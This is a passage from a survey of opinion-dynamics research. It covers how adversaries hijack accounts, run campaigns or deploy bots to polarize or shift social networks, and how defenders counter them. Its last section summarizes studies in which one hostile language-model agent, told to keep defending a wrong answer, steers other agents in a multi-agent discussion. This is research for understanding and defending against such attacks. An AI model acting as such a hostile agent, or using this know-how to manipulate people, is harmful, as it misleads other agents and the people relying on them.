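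The squared budget is harder to justify. Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2017), in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, use the same kind of limit and point out that each further shift in a person's opinion uses more of the budget than the last. This is plausible for persuasion, but it also means that tiny shifts use very little of the budget. Moving 10,000 people by 0.01 each uses as much as moving one person by 1, although a real campaign has to pay to reach all 10,000. There is also no obvious way to convert a campaign's money or staff into a value of R.

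Other limits lead to different targets, even in the chain:

| Limit on the adversary | Worst attack on A, B and C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Squared shifts add up to at most 1 | −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Absolute shifts add up to at most 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.16 |
| No shift is larger than 1 | −1, 1, 1 | 0.63 |

If the limit is on the total absolute shift across everyone, the best attack always concentrates on one person. If the limit is only on each person's shift, the adversary pushes everyone to that limit and chooses a direction for each person. With n people there are 2ⁿ ways to do this, and Gaitonde and colleagues give no exact formula for the best one, but they show that an efficient algorithm can find an attack that achieves at least 64 per cent of the maximum.

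## Outsiders who take over a limited number of accounts

The adversary with a squared budget could nudge thousands of people while using almost none of that budget. A hacker is limited instead by the number of accounts they can break into. Chen and Rácz (2020) study this limit in *Network disruption*, citing a 2018 breach in which attackers could take over nearly 50 million Facebook accounts. In their model, the adversary picks up to k people and replaces their innate opinions with any values between 0 and 1. Opinions then settle according to the unit-weight form of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, and the adversary tries to maximize disagreement, polarization or a mixture of the two.

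Chen and Rácz assume that the hijacked accounts keep averaging their opinions with those of their contacts, like everyone else, because the adversary doesn't want to raise suspicion. This assumption strongly affects which accounts matter.

### Why changed opinions go to an extreme

Suppose two people have innate opinion 1/2 and share a tie of weight 1. The gap between their settled opinions is always a third of the gap between their innate ones, so D = (s₁ − s₂)²/9. If the adversary changes only the first person's innate opinion, D is a U-shaped function of s₁, lowest at 1/2 and highest at the ends of the allowed range, 0 and 1.

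The same is true of any account in any network. With everyone else's innate opinion held fixed, D and P are both convex functions of that account's innate opinion, so they are highest at an end of the scale. An adversary who does as much damage as possible therefore sets the innate opinion of every account it changes to 0 or 1.

| Accounts changed | Innate opinions | Settled opinions | D | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
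| 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1/2 | 1/6, 1/3 | 1/36 | 1/72 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/9 | 1/18 |

The second account adds 3/36 to the disagreement D, three times as much as the first. Each account widens the settled gap by the same 1/6, but D depends on the square of the gap.

This makes the adversary's problem harder to solve. If each new account added less than the one before, repeatedly choosing the best remaining account would guarantee at least 63 per cent of the best possible result. That guarantee doesn't apply here. The adversary also can't try every combination, because there are about 10⁴² ways to choose 20 of 548 accounts and set each to 0 or 1.

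### Limits on the damage per account

Chen and Rácz prove two bounds, in which P′ and D′ are the values after the attack and d is the largest total tie weight of any person:

P′ ≤ P + 3k

D′ ≤ D + 8kd

Both proofs use the fact that each column of the influence table adds up to 1. Changing one innate opinion by at most 1 therefore moves all the settled opinions by at most 1 in total, and changing k of them moves the settled opinions by at most k. The increase in P is no more than the sum of two terms. The first is the sum of the squared movements, which is at most k. The second is twice the sum of each movement times that person's old distance from the average, which is at most 2k. For disagreement, each person's movement affects all of that person's ties, so the bound includes a factor of d. The published proof counts every tie from both ends, but D counts it once, so the same argument gives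 a bound of 4kd.

Gaitonde and colleagues replace this with a limit that doesn't depend on anyone's ties. In a network of n people, hijacking k accounts can raise disagreement by at most k/4 + √(kn)/2. They also show that the increase can be proportional to k. If everyone starts at 0 and every pair has a tie of weight 1/n, setting k accounts to 1 creates disagreement of k(n − k)/(4n), which is close to k/4 while k is small. But if the innate opinions already produce the most disagreement possible, hijacking accounts can't increase it.

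### Informed and simple attacks

Chen and Rácz compared several ways of choosing accounts. Their greedy method tries setting each remaining account's opinion to 0 and to 1, keeps the change that does the most damage, and repeats. It requires data on every tie and every innate opinion. A simpler rule picks the person closest to the average opinion, and another picks the person with the most ties. Both then set that person's opinion to the extreme calculated to do more damage. Chen and Rácz also tested a version of the first of these rules that picks the extreme at random, and a baseline that picks both the account and the extreme at random.

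They tested these methods on simulated networks of 1,000 people, changing up to half of the accounts. The greedy method did best throughout, usually followed by the centrist rule. In a network with no communities, even random changes raised division steadily, and targeting people with many ties was only slightly better than random.

In a network with two communities, random changes lowered both polarization and disagreement. The communities' innate opinions averaged about 0.71 and 0.29, so a coin toss often moved someone towards the other side. Changing half of all accounts this way would move both averages halfway to 0.5, halving the gap between them. The centrist rule with a coin toss also lowered polarization. An adversary who wants to divide people already in two camps has to know which camp each person belongs to.

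The greedy method gave these results on the Twitter and Reddit networks, with a separate run for each measure:

| Accounts changed | Twitter D | Twitter P | Reddit D | Reddit P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 2.12 | 2.34 | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 4.17 | 3.89 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 6.81 | 6.70 | 2.88 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 11.20 | 15.05 | 4.09 | 1.09 |

Chen and Rácz describe the growth as linear in almost every setting. That is roughly right for Twitter, but on Reddit the first 20 accounts raise polarization by 0.65 and the next 180 by only 0.37.

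Taking over 20 accounts, 3.6 per cent of the Twitter network, multiplies disagreement by more than four and polarization by eight. Both started very low, however. With opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, the polarization of the network's 548 people can reach 137. Disagreement once opinions settle can't exceed a quarter of the spread of innate opinions, so its maximum is about 34. The attack therefore raises polarization from 0.2 to 1.7 per cent of its maximum, and disagreement from 1.4 to 6 per cent.

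Choosing a different 20 accounts also couldn't raise disagreement much more than the greedy method does. Innate opinions on Twitter average 0.602 with a standard deviation of 0.08, so moving 20 of them to 0 raises the innate spread from about 3.5 to at most 10.5. This limits disagreement to about 2.6 for any choice of 20 accounts, and the greedy method reaches 2.12.

### Which accounts do the damage

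Suppose everyone in a large, dense network agrees, and the adversary moves one person's innate opinion by 1. If that person has d ties of weight 1, their expressed opinion settles about 1/(1 + d) away from their contacts' opinions, which hardly move. The last column shows the result if the hijacked account were fully stubborn instead.

| Ties of the hijacked account | Added P | Added D | Added D if fully stubborn |
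|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.083 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 100 |

Friends quickly pull a well-connected account's opinion back toward their own, which helps explain why targeting people with many ties did so poorly. The Twitter figures are consistent with this. If an account with one tie moves from 0.6 to 0, it adds about 0.6²/4 = 0.09 to disagreement, so 20 of them would add 1.8, close to the 1.64 that the greedy method added.

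Much of the measured damage may therefore come from hijacked accounts at the edge of the network disagreeing with their own contacts. Moving 20 people from 0.6 to 0 lowers the sum of all settled opinions by 12. If half of that drop is in the hijacked accounts' own opinions, the other 528 people move by about 0.01 each. Chen and Rácz conclude that simple methods can significantly disrupt a network, which is true of D and P but not of most people's opinions.

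If hijacked accounts keep a fixed opinion, the best-connected ones do the most damage, and the bound of 3k no longer holds. Suppose 2,001 people have innate opinion 1, and one of them has 1,000 friends who have no other ties. The remaining 1,000 people have no contact with this group. If a hacker changes the central person's innate opinion to 0, the friends pull that person's expressed opinion back to 0.998, and polarization barely changes. If the account's expressed opinion instead stays at 0, the friends' opinions all drop to 1/2, and polarization rises from 0 to about 126.

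### An adversary who sees only the ties

An outsider can often see who follows whom on a social network, but has a hard time finding out people's innate opinions. In *Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, Tu, Neumann and Gionis therefore ask how much damage an adversary can do when it knows only who is connected to whom. The adversary can set the opinions of k accounts to 1 but not to 0, which represents radicalizing people on an issue where most hold moderate views. It chooses the accounts as if everyone's innate opinion were 0.

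The two-person network shows why an adversary can succeed even if it sees only the tie between the people. They look identical to it, so it has to guess whose innate opinion to change. If their innate opinions are 0.51 and 0.49, changing the first creates more disagreement, but changing the second still creates 92 per cent as much. If their opinions are 0.75 and 0.25, changing the second creates only 11 per cent as much disagreement as changing the first.

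In larger networks, choosing accounts resembles a well-known problem called maximum cut: divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that the ties between the groups have the largest possible total weight. The connection comes from writing settled disagreement in terms of innate opinions. For the chain of A, B and C with innate opinions a, b and c,

D = (a − b)²/16 + (b − c)²/16 + 3(a − c)²/32.

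If everyone starts at 0 and the adversary sets k people to 1, only pairs with one changed and one unchanged member count. The adversary therefore wants the heaviest cut with k people on one side, in a new network where the A-B and B-C ties each weigh 1/16 and the A-C tie weighs 3/32, although A and C have never met. Changing only A gives a cut of 5/32, while changing only B gives 4/32.

In other networks some of these weights are negative, which rules out existing methods, so Tu and colleagues designed a new algorithm. It is guaranteed to find a cut with at least a third of the weight of the heaviest cut when k is close to half the population, but only about 2 per cent of that weight when k is a tenth of the population.

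Their main theorem compares this adversary with one who also knows the opinions. It writes each innate opinion as a common value plus a personal deviation, and uses "discord" for either D or P. It then sets three conditions, which must hold for every possible choice of k accounts:

1. The interaction between the adversary's changes and the existing opinions must not reduce discord by more than a small fraction of its initial value.
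2. The deviations of those k people, with everyone else at the common value, must produce only a small fraction of the initial discord.
3. The interaction between those deviations and an equal shift of the same k people must also be small compared with the initial discord.

If each fraction is at most one fifth, an adversary who sees only the ties can still create discord within a constant factor of the maximum, though that factor can be very large. With a tenth of the accounts, the adversary is guaranteed only about half a per cent of the maximum discord.

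The conditions also match low initial discord less closely than Tu and colleagues suggest. Halving every deviation cuts the initial discord to a quarter but the third quantity only to a half, so the condition becomes harder to meet. In the two-person network, the first condition never holds, even at 0.51 and 0.49, where the adversary loses almost nothing by guessing. The case for attacks that use only the ties therefore rests more on the experiments than on the theorem.

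### Why the best attack is hard to compute

Chen and Rácz suspected that no efficient method could always find the best accounts. Tu and colleagues prove that maximizing disagreement is NP-hard, so an efficient method for doing it would also solve a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Their proof takes the network from any maximum-cut problem and treats it as a social network with extremely weak ties. People then express almost exactly their innate opinions, so the disagreement, scaled back up, is almost exactly four times the weight of the cut. Rounding removes the small error because the weight of a cut in the original problem is a whole number. Anyone who could always find the worst attack could therefore also find the maximum cut.

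The hardness result holds even if everyone agrees at the start and the adversary may change every account. *Wiser than the Wisest of Crowds* (2024) proves a similar result for an adversary who targets polarization by changing people's stubbornness instead of their innate opinions. These results give a network little protection, because an adversary doesn't need the best attack, and on Twitter the greedy method already came close to the upper limit.

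### How much the opinions are worth

Tu and colleagues measured how much disagreement rose when an adversary changed 10 per cent of the accounts in small networks and 1 per cent in large ones. The last two networks in the table are samples of Twitter users connected to American politics.

| Network | Standard deviation of innate opinions | Ties and opinions known | Only ties known | Random accounts | Accounts with most ties |
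|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 548 people | 0.08 | +447% | +465% | +216% | +106% |
| Political blogs, 1,222 | 0.13 | +664% | +656% | +217% | +75% |
| US Twitter, 3,999 | 0.30 | +7.4% | +5.3% | −0.1% | −0.9% |
| US Twitter, 21,999 | 0.14 | +86% | +84% | +22% | −2.4% |

The adversary with less information does slightly better in the first row. This can happen because the informed methods are greedy and can miss the best combination of accounts. The informed adversary's advantage is largest in the third network. Across the networks, the standard deviation of innate opinions explained 62 per cent of the variation in how well the ties-only methods did compared with the informed ones, while initial disagreement explained only 8 per cent.

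Several of the networks are built in a way that favours the ties-only adversary. Tu and colleagues had no data on the blogs' opinions, so they drew them at random around 0.1 for one political camp and 0.3 for the other. Jalan and Papachristou put the same camps at opposite ends of the scale. The sample of 3,999 users, whose widely spread opinions were estimated from the accounts they follow, is probably a better guide to a divided public.

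The percentages also depend heavily on the starting value. On Reddit, polarization rose to 134 times its starting value when Tu and colleagues changed a tenth of the accounts, and to about 13 times when Chen and Rácz changed 50 accounts. The absolute increases were similar, at 0.71 and 0.81, but the multiples differ because Chen and Rácz's starting value was 13 times as high.

### Follower lists and account security

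If hiding follower lists forced an adversary to pick accounts at random, it would cut the rise in disagreement by about half in the smallest Twitter network and by three quarters in the largest. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because replies and reposts reveal many ties. The 548-person network consists of such public interactions rather than follower lists. An adversary also doesn't need to see the whole network to estimate its own effect on someone. *Sublinear-Time Opinion Estimation in the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Neumann, Dong and Peng, 2024) shows that when everyone has the same number of ties, a person's settled opinion can be approximated from a neighbourhood whose size doesn't depend on the size of the network.

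Hiding the ties would also leave the centrist rule partly usable. An adversary can recognize a moderate without a follower list, and needs the list only to work out which extreme would do more damage. Where there are no camps, choosing the extreme at random works about as well. Tu and colleagues suggest that findings like theirs could guide policy on what data platforms share, but they caution that real adversaries may not be able to change opinions as completely as the model assumes.

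The bounds imply that halving the number of hijacked accounts halves the maximum polarization they can add. The model is a poor guide to which accounts to protect first, because the answer reverses when hijacked accounts are no longer influenced by their contacts. A hacker has no reason to let contacts influence a hijacked account, so a platform shouldn't conclude from these experiments that it can safely neglect its best-connected accounts.

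Jalan and Papachristou propose making an account's past positions more visible, so that they are harder to misrepresent. This should work well against the attacks in Chen and Rácz's model, which move a person's innate opinion from the centre to an extreme in one step. It would be less effective against an adversary who changes the account's position gradually.

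## Outsiders who push one opinion

An outsider who wants discord moves some people up and others down. A promoter wants everyone to move the same way, and measures success by the average opinion. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a promoter can change people's innate opinions, fix their expressed opinions or change their susceptibility. These interventions have very different effects, even in the chain of A, B and C. Suppose all three innate opinions are 0 and the unit-weight form applies:

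| Intervention | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A's innate opinion to 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1/3 |
| Set B's innate opinion to 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| Fix A's expressed opinion at 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 8/15 |
| Fix B's expressed opinion at 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| Change anyone's susceptibility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average because B's extra contact also pulls B's opinion back further. When the promoter fixes an expressed opinion, the neighbours can no longer pull it back, so B's extra contact only helps the promoter.

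The size of that advantage follows from the influence table. Fixing someone's expressed opinion at 1 has the same effect on the network as giving them an innate opinion extreme enough that they settle at exactly 1. A's innate opinion has weight 5/8 in A's settled opinion, so A would need an innate opinion of 8/5. B's has weight 1/2, so B would need 2. The three settled opinions therefore sum to 8/5 when A is fixed and 2 when B is fixed. Well-connected people keep little of their innate opinion, so the advantage grows with the number of ties. For example, if everyone's innate opinion is 0 and an account has 100 ties of weight 1, fixing its expressed opinion at 1 adds between 51 and 101 to the sum of settled opinions. Changing its innate opinion to 1 adds only 1.

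### Choosing accounts for a campaign

In *Opinion maximization in social networks*, Gionis, Terzi and Tsaparas (2013) ask which k people's expressed opinions a campaign should fix at 1 to maximize the sum of opinions. They target expressed opinions because they consider these easier to change than innate ones.

Finding the best k people is NP-hard. The proof uses the problem of finding a vertex cover, which is a set of people that includes at least one end of every tie. Suppose everyone has d ties of weight 1 and innate opinion 0. A person outside the campaign settles at d/(1 + d) if all their neighbours are in it, and lower otherwise. The sum of opinions therefore reaches its upper limit only if no two people outside the campaign share a tie, which means that the chosen people form a vertex cover. No known efficient method can always determine whether a vertex cover of a given size exists.

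A promoter who repeatedly adds the account that raises the sum most is guaranteed at least 63 per cent of the largest possible increase, because each account adds no more than it would have added to a smaller campaign. This greedy method has no such guarantee for adversaries seeking discord.

In the random-walk interpretation of settled opinions, a campaign account stops every walk that reaches it and gives that walk the value 1. An additional account therefore gains only from walks that the earlier accounts have not already stopped.

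In the chain, the greedy method first fixes B, which raises the sum to 2, and then A or C, which raises it to 2.5. The best pair is A and C, with a sum of 2.67. The greedy method misses this pair because B is the best single choice, but its sum is still 94 per cent of the maximum.

All this assumes that people listen to an account however far it is from their own view. *Static and Dynamic Strategies for Influencing Opinions in Social Networks* (Tarantino, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) studies stubborn accounts in a bounded-confidence model, where people ignore opinions that differ from their own by more than a set limit. An account at 1 has no direct effect on people near 0 if the gap exceeds that limit, so a campaign may need accounts with more moderate positions.

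### Changing how persuadable people are

The last row of the opening table contains only zeros because changing susceptibility makes no difference when everyone agrees. A promoter who uses this method needs at least one person who already holds a favourable opinion.

Abebe, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Opinion Dynamics Optimization by Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion via Non-Convex Local Search*, study the method in the susceptibility form. If the promoter can choose any susceptibility from 0 to 1, the best choice is to make the person with the highest innate opinion fully stubborn and everyone else fully susceptible. In a connected network, everyone then adopts that person's opinion.

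The problem is harder if each person's stubbornness must stay within a range, such as 0.1 to 0.9. Abebe and colleagues prove that making someone more stubborn raises everyone's settled opinion if that person's innate opinion is above their expressed opinion, and lowers everyone's if it is below. So the best stubbornness for each person is at one end of the range.

To find which end of the stubbornness range is best for each person, the promoter starts with everyone as stubborn as the range allows. Whenever someone's innate opinion is below their expressed opinion, the promoter makes that person as susceptible as possible. Each change raises expressed opinions across the whole network, so nobody needs to be switched back. The procedure ends at the best solution even though the sum of opinions is neither a convex nor a concave function of stubbornness, which an earlier version of the paper,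 from 2018, overlooked. Abebe and colleagues ran the method on networks of up to about 65 million people.

Suppose A's innate opinion is 1, B's and C's are 0, and everyone has stubbornness 0.5. The average opinion settles at 0.278. If the promoter raises A's stubbornness to 0.9 and lowers B's and C's to 0.1, the average rises to 0.791, although nobody's innate opinion has changed. A real promoter could hardly change the stubbornness of a whole population. If the promoter can change it for only k people, finding the best changes is NP-hard, and Abebe and colleagues leave open whether any efficient method can guarantee a good result.

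A promoter who relies on one very favourable person also needs an accurate estimate of that person's innate opinion. In *Robust Opinion Maximization*, Theologis, Terzi and colleagues (2026) assume that the promoter may overestimate people's innate opinions, and they maximize the average opinion in the worst case. The promoter first decides how much influence each person's innate opinion should have on the average, then sets everyone's stubbornness to produce that influence.

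Suppose three people have estimated innate opinions of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, but one of them may really be at 0, and the promoter doesn't know which. If the first person has all the influence, the worst-case average is 0. The plan with the highest worst-case average gives the three people 24, 29 and 47 per cent of the influence, so that each contributes about 0.235 to the average. The least favourable person therefore gets the most influence. The average is 0.71 if the estimates are right and 0.47 if any one of them is wrong. When the possible errors are small, relying on one person can still be best. Theologis and colleagues report that their method handles networks of a million people in minutes.

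### News sources that never adapt

A newspaper or television channel reaches many people at once, and its opinion need not move towards theirs. Out and colleagues add two such sources to the unit-weight form. Each person follows exactly one of them, through a tie of weight β(1 + d), where d is the person's total tie weight to other people. One source's opinion is fixed at (1 + γ)m, capped at 1, and the other's at (1 − γ)m, where m is the average innate opinion and γ measures how biased the sources are.

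If everyone has the same d, the new average is

(1 − h) × m + h × (average position of the sources, weighted by followers),

where h = β(1 + d) / (1 + β(1 + d)).

With β = 0.1 and 44 ties per person, a source receives 9 per cent of each follower's attention, but h is 0.82, meaning that the sources determine 82 per cent of the network's average opinion. Friends receive most of each person's attention, but they only pass on opinions that came from the sources or from someone's innate opinion, and innate opinions receive 2 per cent of attention. This result again depends on the unit-weight form. If people divided the attention left over from the source equally between friends and innate opinions, h would be 0.17.

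Out and colleagues give false balance as one reason a source may be biased. False balance is coverage that tries to present both sides of a dispute but overrepresents one, as when news media gave too much attention to people who doubted climate change. Suppose 90 per cent of the public hold opinion 0 and 10 per cent hold opinion 1, so the average is 0.1. A channel that everyone follows invites one guest from each side, which places its coverage at 0.5. Even if nobody at the channel intends to shift opinion, the public's average rises to 0.43 with h = 0.82 and to 0.17 with h = 0.17.

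A single source that does adapt has almost no effect. The sum of all opinions, including the source's, stays constant, so the audience's sum can rise only by as much as the source's opinion falls. Suppose 4,039 people have an average innate opinion of 0.5 and the source starts at 0.55. Their average can rise by at most 0.00014, compared with 0.041 if the source never moves. Out and colleagues conclude that media should face public scrutiny and peer pressure. But their adapting source gives its innate opinion a weight of 1 and its audience a combined weight of about 18,000, so the audience almost entirely determines the opinion it expresses. Real news organisations are somewhere between this source and one that never moves, and the model is little help in estimating how much moderate scrutiny would achieve.

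### How long radicalization takes

Out and colleagues then repeat the process over many periods, each of which could stand for a new public issue. People begin each period with the opinions they held at the end of the last one, and the sources reposition themselves around the new average. If a share f of people follow the higher source, each period multiplies the average by

1 + γh(2f − 1).

Out and colleagues count the network as radicalized when the higher source reaches 1, the end of the scale. With γ = 0.1, this happens at an average of 0.91. Starting from 0.5, with β and the number of ties as before, the formula gives:

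| Share following the higher source | Periods needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8 |
| 75% | 15 |
| 60% | 37 |
| 51% | 366 |
| 2,020 of 4,039 people | About 29,500 |

The growth compounds because the higher source stays 10 per cent above an average that it has helped to raise. A source with a fixed position could only draw people towards that position. Even with repositioning, the average levels off below 1 if the lower source keeps some followers, for example at 0.94 when the share is 60 per cent.

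If the two sources have the same number of followers and everyone has the same number of ties, the average never changes. But the starting innate opinions stop mattering in the long run, and people end up with a mixture of the two sources' positions. The stronger the sources are, the closer each person ends up to the one they follow.

The experiments used a Facebook network of 4,039 people, a Wikipedia network of 7,115 and random networks of similar size, all with randomly generated innate opinions. The results stayed close to the formulas even though people in the real networks have very different numbers of ties, except when the split was exactly even. In that case, the average stayed constant in random networks where everyone had the same number of ties, but in the real ones it drifted to 0 in some runs and to 1 in others, probably because chance gave one source better-connected followers.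 Out and colleagues stress that a lead of one follower is enough to radicalize a network. This means little in practice because it would take 29,500 elections or news topics (last row of the table), far longer than the model's other assumptions could hold.

### Bots and fading memory

Singh, Moharir and Saharsrabudhe (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays*, study people who can only say yes or no and who remember only the last few things each contact said. A person's belief is the probability that they say yes. It has a constant part, c, and each remembered yes adds a fixed amount, g, weighted by the attention the person gives to that contact. If people remember M statements from each contact, everyone's belief settles at

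p = c / (1 − gM),

whatever the network looks like.

A bot says yes with a fixed probability. Singh and colleagues prove that, when g is positive, a single bot raises everyone's belief exactly when its probability of saying yes exceeds p. Suppose c is 0.2 and g is 0.1. If people remember five statements, p is 0.4, so a bot that says yes with probability 0.3 lowers everyone's belief. If they remember only three, p is 0.29, so the same bot raises everyone's belief.

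The threshold is the same for every network because, without bots, everyone has the same belief. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, people express different opinions, so the threshold depends on who follows the account. A fixed account with one follower raises opinions if its position is above that follower's current expressed opinion. An account with many followers can raise some people's opinions and lower others'.

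The size of a bot's effect still depends on the network. Singh and colleagues compare a bot that influences only a central hub with one that also influences everyone connected to the hub. The second has at least as large an effect on each person, whichever direction it pushes, because its message reaches the hub's connections directly instead of weakening on the way through the hub.

### Winning a majority

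The average opinion can favour a promoter's side even when most people do not. In the opening table, fixing A's expressed opinion at 1 gives an average of 0.53, but B and C are still below 0.5. In a referendum, a promoter would care about the median, which is the opinion of the person in the middle. Fixing B's expressed opinion at 1 instead brings the median to exactly 0.5.

Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rewiring the Majority*, try to move the median across 0.5 by adding ties. Ties are one-way and susceptibility is fixed, so a newly followed account takes some of the attention a person gave to others. The problem is NP-hard even if everyone has the same susceptibility and all innate opinions are 0 or 1. *Voting-based Opinion Maximization* (2022) shows another difficulty with such goals, proving that several measures based on votes lack the diminishing returns that the 63 per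 cent guarantee requires. One new tie may move nobody across 0.5, while two together move someone across.

One of Biondi and colleagues' methods looks for people just on the wrong side of 0.5 and connects them to accounts with much more favourable opinions than those they already follow. Another adjusts many possible ties at once to raise a smoothed version of the median. With susceptibility 0.8 for everyone, the smallest successful additions they report are:

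| Network | New ties, as a share of existing ones | New ties per person or blog |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 5% | 1.6 |
| Political blogs | 11% | 1.7 |
| Twitter | 27% | 3.6 |

Reddit needed few new ties because its median was already close to 0.5. On the political blogs, none of the tested methods that changed people's stubbornness reached the target. These figures assume that everyone accepts every suggestion, and they also depend on who is stubborn. On Twitter, the people with favourable opinions were relatively central. When Biondi and colleagues made central users the most susceptible, no choice of new ties moved the median across 0.5. When they made central users the least susceptible, several methods succeeded with fewer ties than before.

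### Communities as barriers and amplifiers

A community with few outside ties keeps a campaign's influence in. Suppose two equal groups have innate opinion 0, and everyone in the first group follows a fixed account at 1 with weight 1. In the average network with two groups, the unit-weight form gives:

| Cross-group ties per person | Targeted group | Other group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
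| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

With fewer cross-group ties, the campaign has less effect on the other group and on the average, but more on the group it targets, because the other group has less influence on that group. Bolzern, Colombo and Piccardi (2024) find the same two effects in *Manipulating Opinions in Social Networks With Community Structure*. Communities hinder spread through the whole population, but they amplify a campaign's effect when the community itself is the target. They also find that social media are most open to effective attacks that need few resources when some users have far more ties than others. This fits the calculation for fixed accounts, whose effect grows with their number of ties.

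In simulations by Biondi and colleagues, a division between communities could help someone promoting an opinion once new ties crossed it. The network had 100 people in two communities, and 20 of them had favourable innate opinions. The median opinion started lower when all 20 were in one community than when they were spread across both. But new ties generally moved the median further when the 20 were together, probably because the ties connected other people to a group whose members reinforced one another.

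### Countering a campaign

A defender who wants to lower the average opinion faces the same problem as a promoter who wants to raise it, with the opinion scale reversed. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (Hunter and Zaman, 2018) studies how to place stubborn accounts in a network that already contains some, as a defender who acts after the promoter would have to do.

Suppose the promoter has fixed A at 1 in the chain, which makes the average 0.53. If the defender fixes C at 0, the average falls to 0.44. If the defender fixes B at 0 instead, the promoter's message never gets past A, and the average falls to 0.33. But if the promoter fixed B at 1 first, the defender can only reduce the average from 0.67 to 0.50. The random-walk argument still holds when the promoter's accounts are in the network, so a defender who adds accounts greedily also gets at least 63 per cent of the largest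 possible reduction.

The defender could also change ties. *Leveraging Network Topology in a Two-way Competition for Influence* (2025) studies two competing stubborn agents in the Friedkin-Johnsen model and finds that a sequence of changes to the network can make the less influential agent more influential than its rival.

Singh and colleagues propose counter-bots and give an exact condition for cancelling a campaign. For each person, the bots' signed distances from p, weighted by the attention that person gives each bot, must add up to zero. If p is 0.4, a hostile bot that says yes 90 per cent of the time is 0.5 above p. A counter-bot that says yes 15 per cent of the time is 0.25 below p, so each person has to give it twice as much attention as they give the hostile bot. If the counter-bot misses some of the hostile bot's followers, the cancellation is incomplete. The defender therefore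 needs to know who follows the hostile bot and how much attention they give it, which is much harder than detecting the bot.

Education and public information need less precision, because they change innate opinions. In the unit-weight form with mutual ties, a defender can therefore start with whoever is easiest to reach. The choice of people matters again when ties are one-way or susceptibility varies. For that case, Cianfanelli, Como and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal interventions in opinion dynamics on large-scale, time-varying, random networks*, design interventions for a planner who doesn't know who is connected to whom. The planner groups people by their number of incoming and outgoing ties, stubbornness and innate opinion, then decides how many people in each group to target. They assume the ties are redrawn at random in every round, but in a numerical example the plan also worked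 well on a fixed network. A promoter could use the same statistics, so hiding individual ties would not be enough to prevent well-targeted campaigns.

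## Networks of AI agents

Developers now connect language models to one another. In a typical system, several agents, each running a language model with its own instructions, answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The Friedkin-Johnsen model describes this kind of process, and researchers can study it more closely in agents than in people. They can fix who reads whose messages, record every message and ask each agent for its opinion after every round.

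In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) used the model to study how much damage one hostile agent can do to a network of AI agents. In their version, an opinion is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer, and the rule averages each probability separately. An agent's innate opinion is its answer before it reads any messages, which depends on its training and instructions. A tie means that one agent reads another's messages, and the tie's weight is how much those messages influence the reader.

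Each agent also gives some weight to its own current answer. Suppose an agent gives 20 per cent of the weight to its innate opinion, 40 per cent to its current answer and 40 per cent to its neighbours' average. Once opinions settle, its current and next answers are the same, so only the other two weights determine its final opinion. That opinion is one third its innate opinion plus two thirds its neighbours' average, the same as for an agent with susceptibility 2/3 that gives its current answer no weight.

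### How well the rule fits

Abedini and colleagues tested six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B. The agents discussed 100 everyday reasoning questions and 100 questions about which software tool suits a task. After each of ten rounds, every agent stated a probability for each option. The agents never saw the Friedkin-Johnsen equations. The researchers fitted the stubbornness and tie weights to the stated probabilities afterwards.

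Depending on the language model and task, the fitted rule explained 85 to 98 per cent of the variation in the probabilities. When the researchers fitted it only to the rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict the last three, it explained 77 to 97 per cent. The fit was worst for Ministral-3-14B, the smallest of the six models. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) also reports large differences between models, with an almost perfect fit for DeepSeek V3 and a poor one for Mistral Large.

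These percentages are easier to achieve than they seem, because opinions have often nearly settled by the later rounds. Suppose the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each moves up or down at random by about 0.02 in a round. Predicting no change would explain more than 99 per cent of the variation in the probabilities, but none of the variation in the changes.

In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) instead measured how well the Friedkin-Johnsen rule explained changes in the agents' opinions. Groups of three agents diagnosed diseases from lists of symptoms. The rule explained 30 to 37 per cent of the variation in these changes in the discussions used for fitting, but only 4 to 12 per cent in new discussions of the same cases. Predicting a new discussion is also harder than predicting the end of one already under way, so the results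 of both studies can be correct.

Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* that an agent's fitted stubbornness and influence also changed from question to question. Agents that were more confident in their first answers tended to be more stubborn and to gain more influence, which helps the group only if confident agents are more often right. The groups usually reached consensus, which in the model can happen only if all agents with any stubbornness share the same innate opinion, for example because only one agent is stubborn.

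### One unyielding agent

Abedini and colleagues instructed the hostile agent in their experiments to keep defending a wrong answer, so it counts as fully stubborn in the model. If the other agents are not stubborn at all, the model predicts that they will all eventually adopt the hostile agent's answer. If they are somewhat stubborn, the outcome depends on the hostile agent's position in the network. In a star-shaped network, all agents except the central one, the hub, exchange messages only with the hub. In a fully connected network, every agent reads every other agent's messages.

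The first two columns of numbers below give the weight that the model predicts the attacker's answer will have in the group's average settled opinion, for six agents that divide their attention equally among their neighbours. The last column gives the measured success rate, which is the share of the other agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. It covers only questions that these agents all answered correctly without an attacker.

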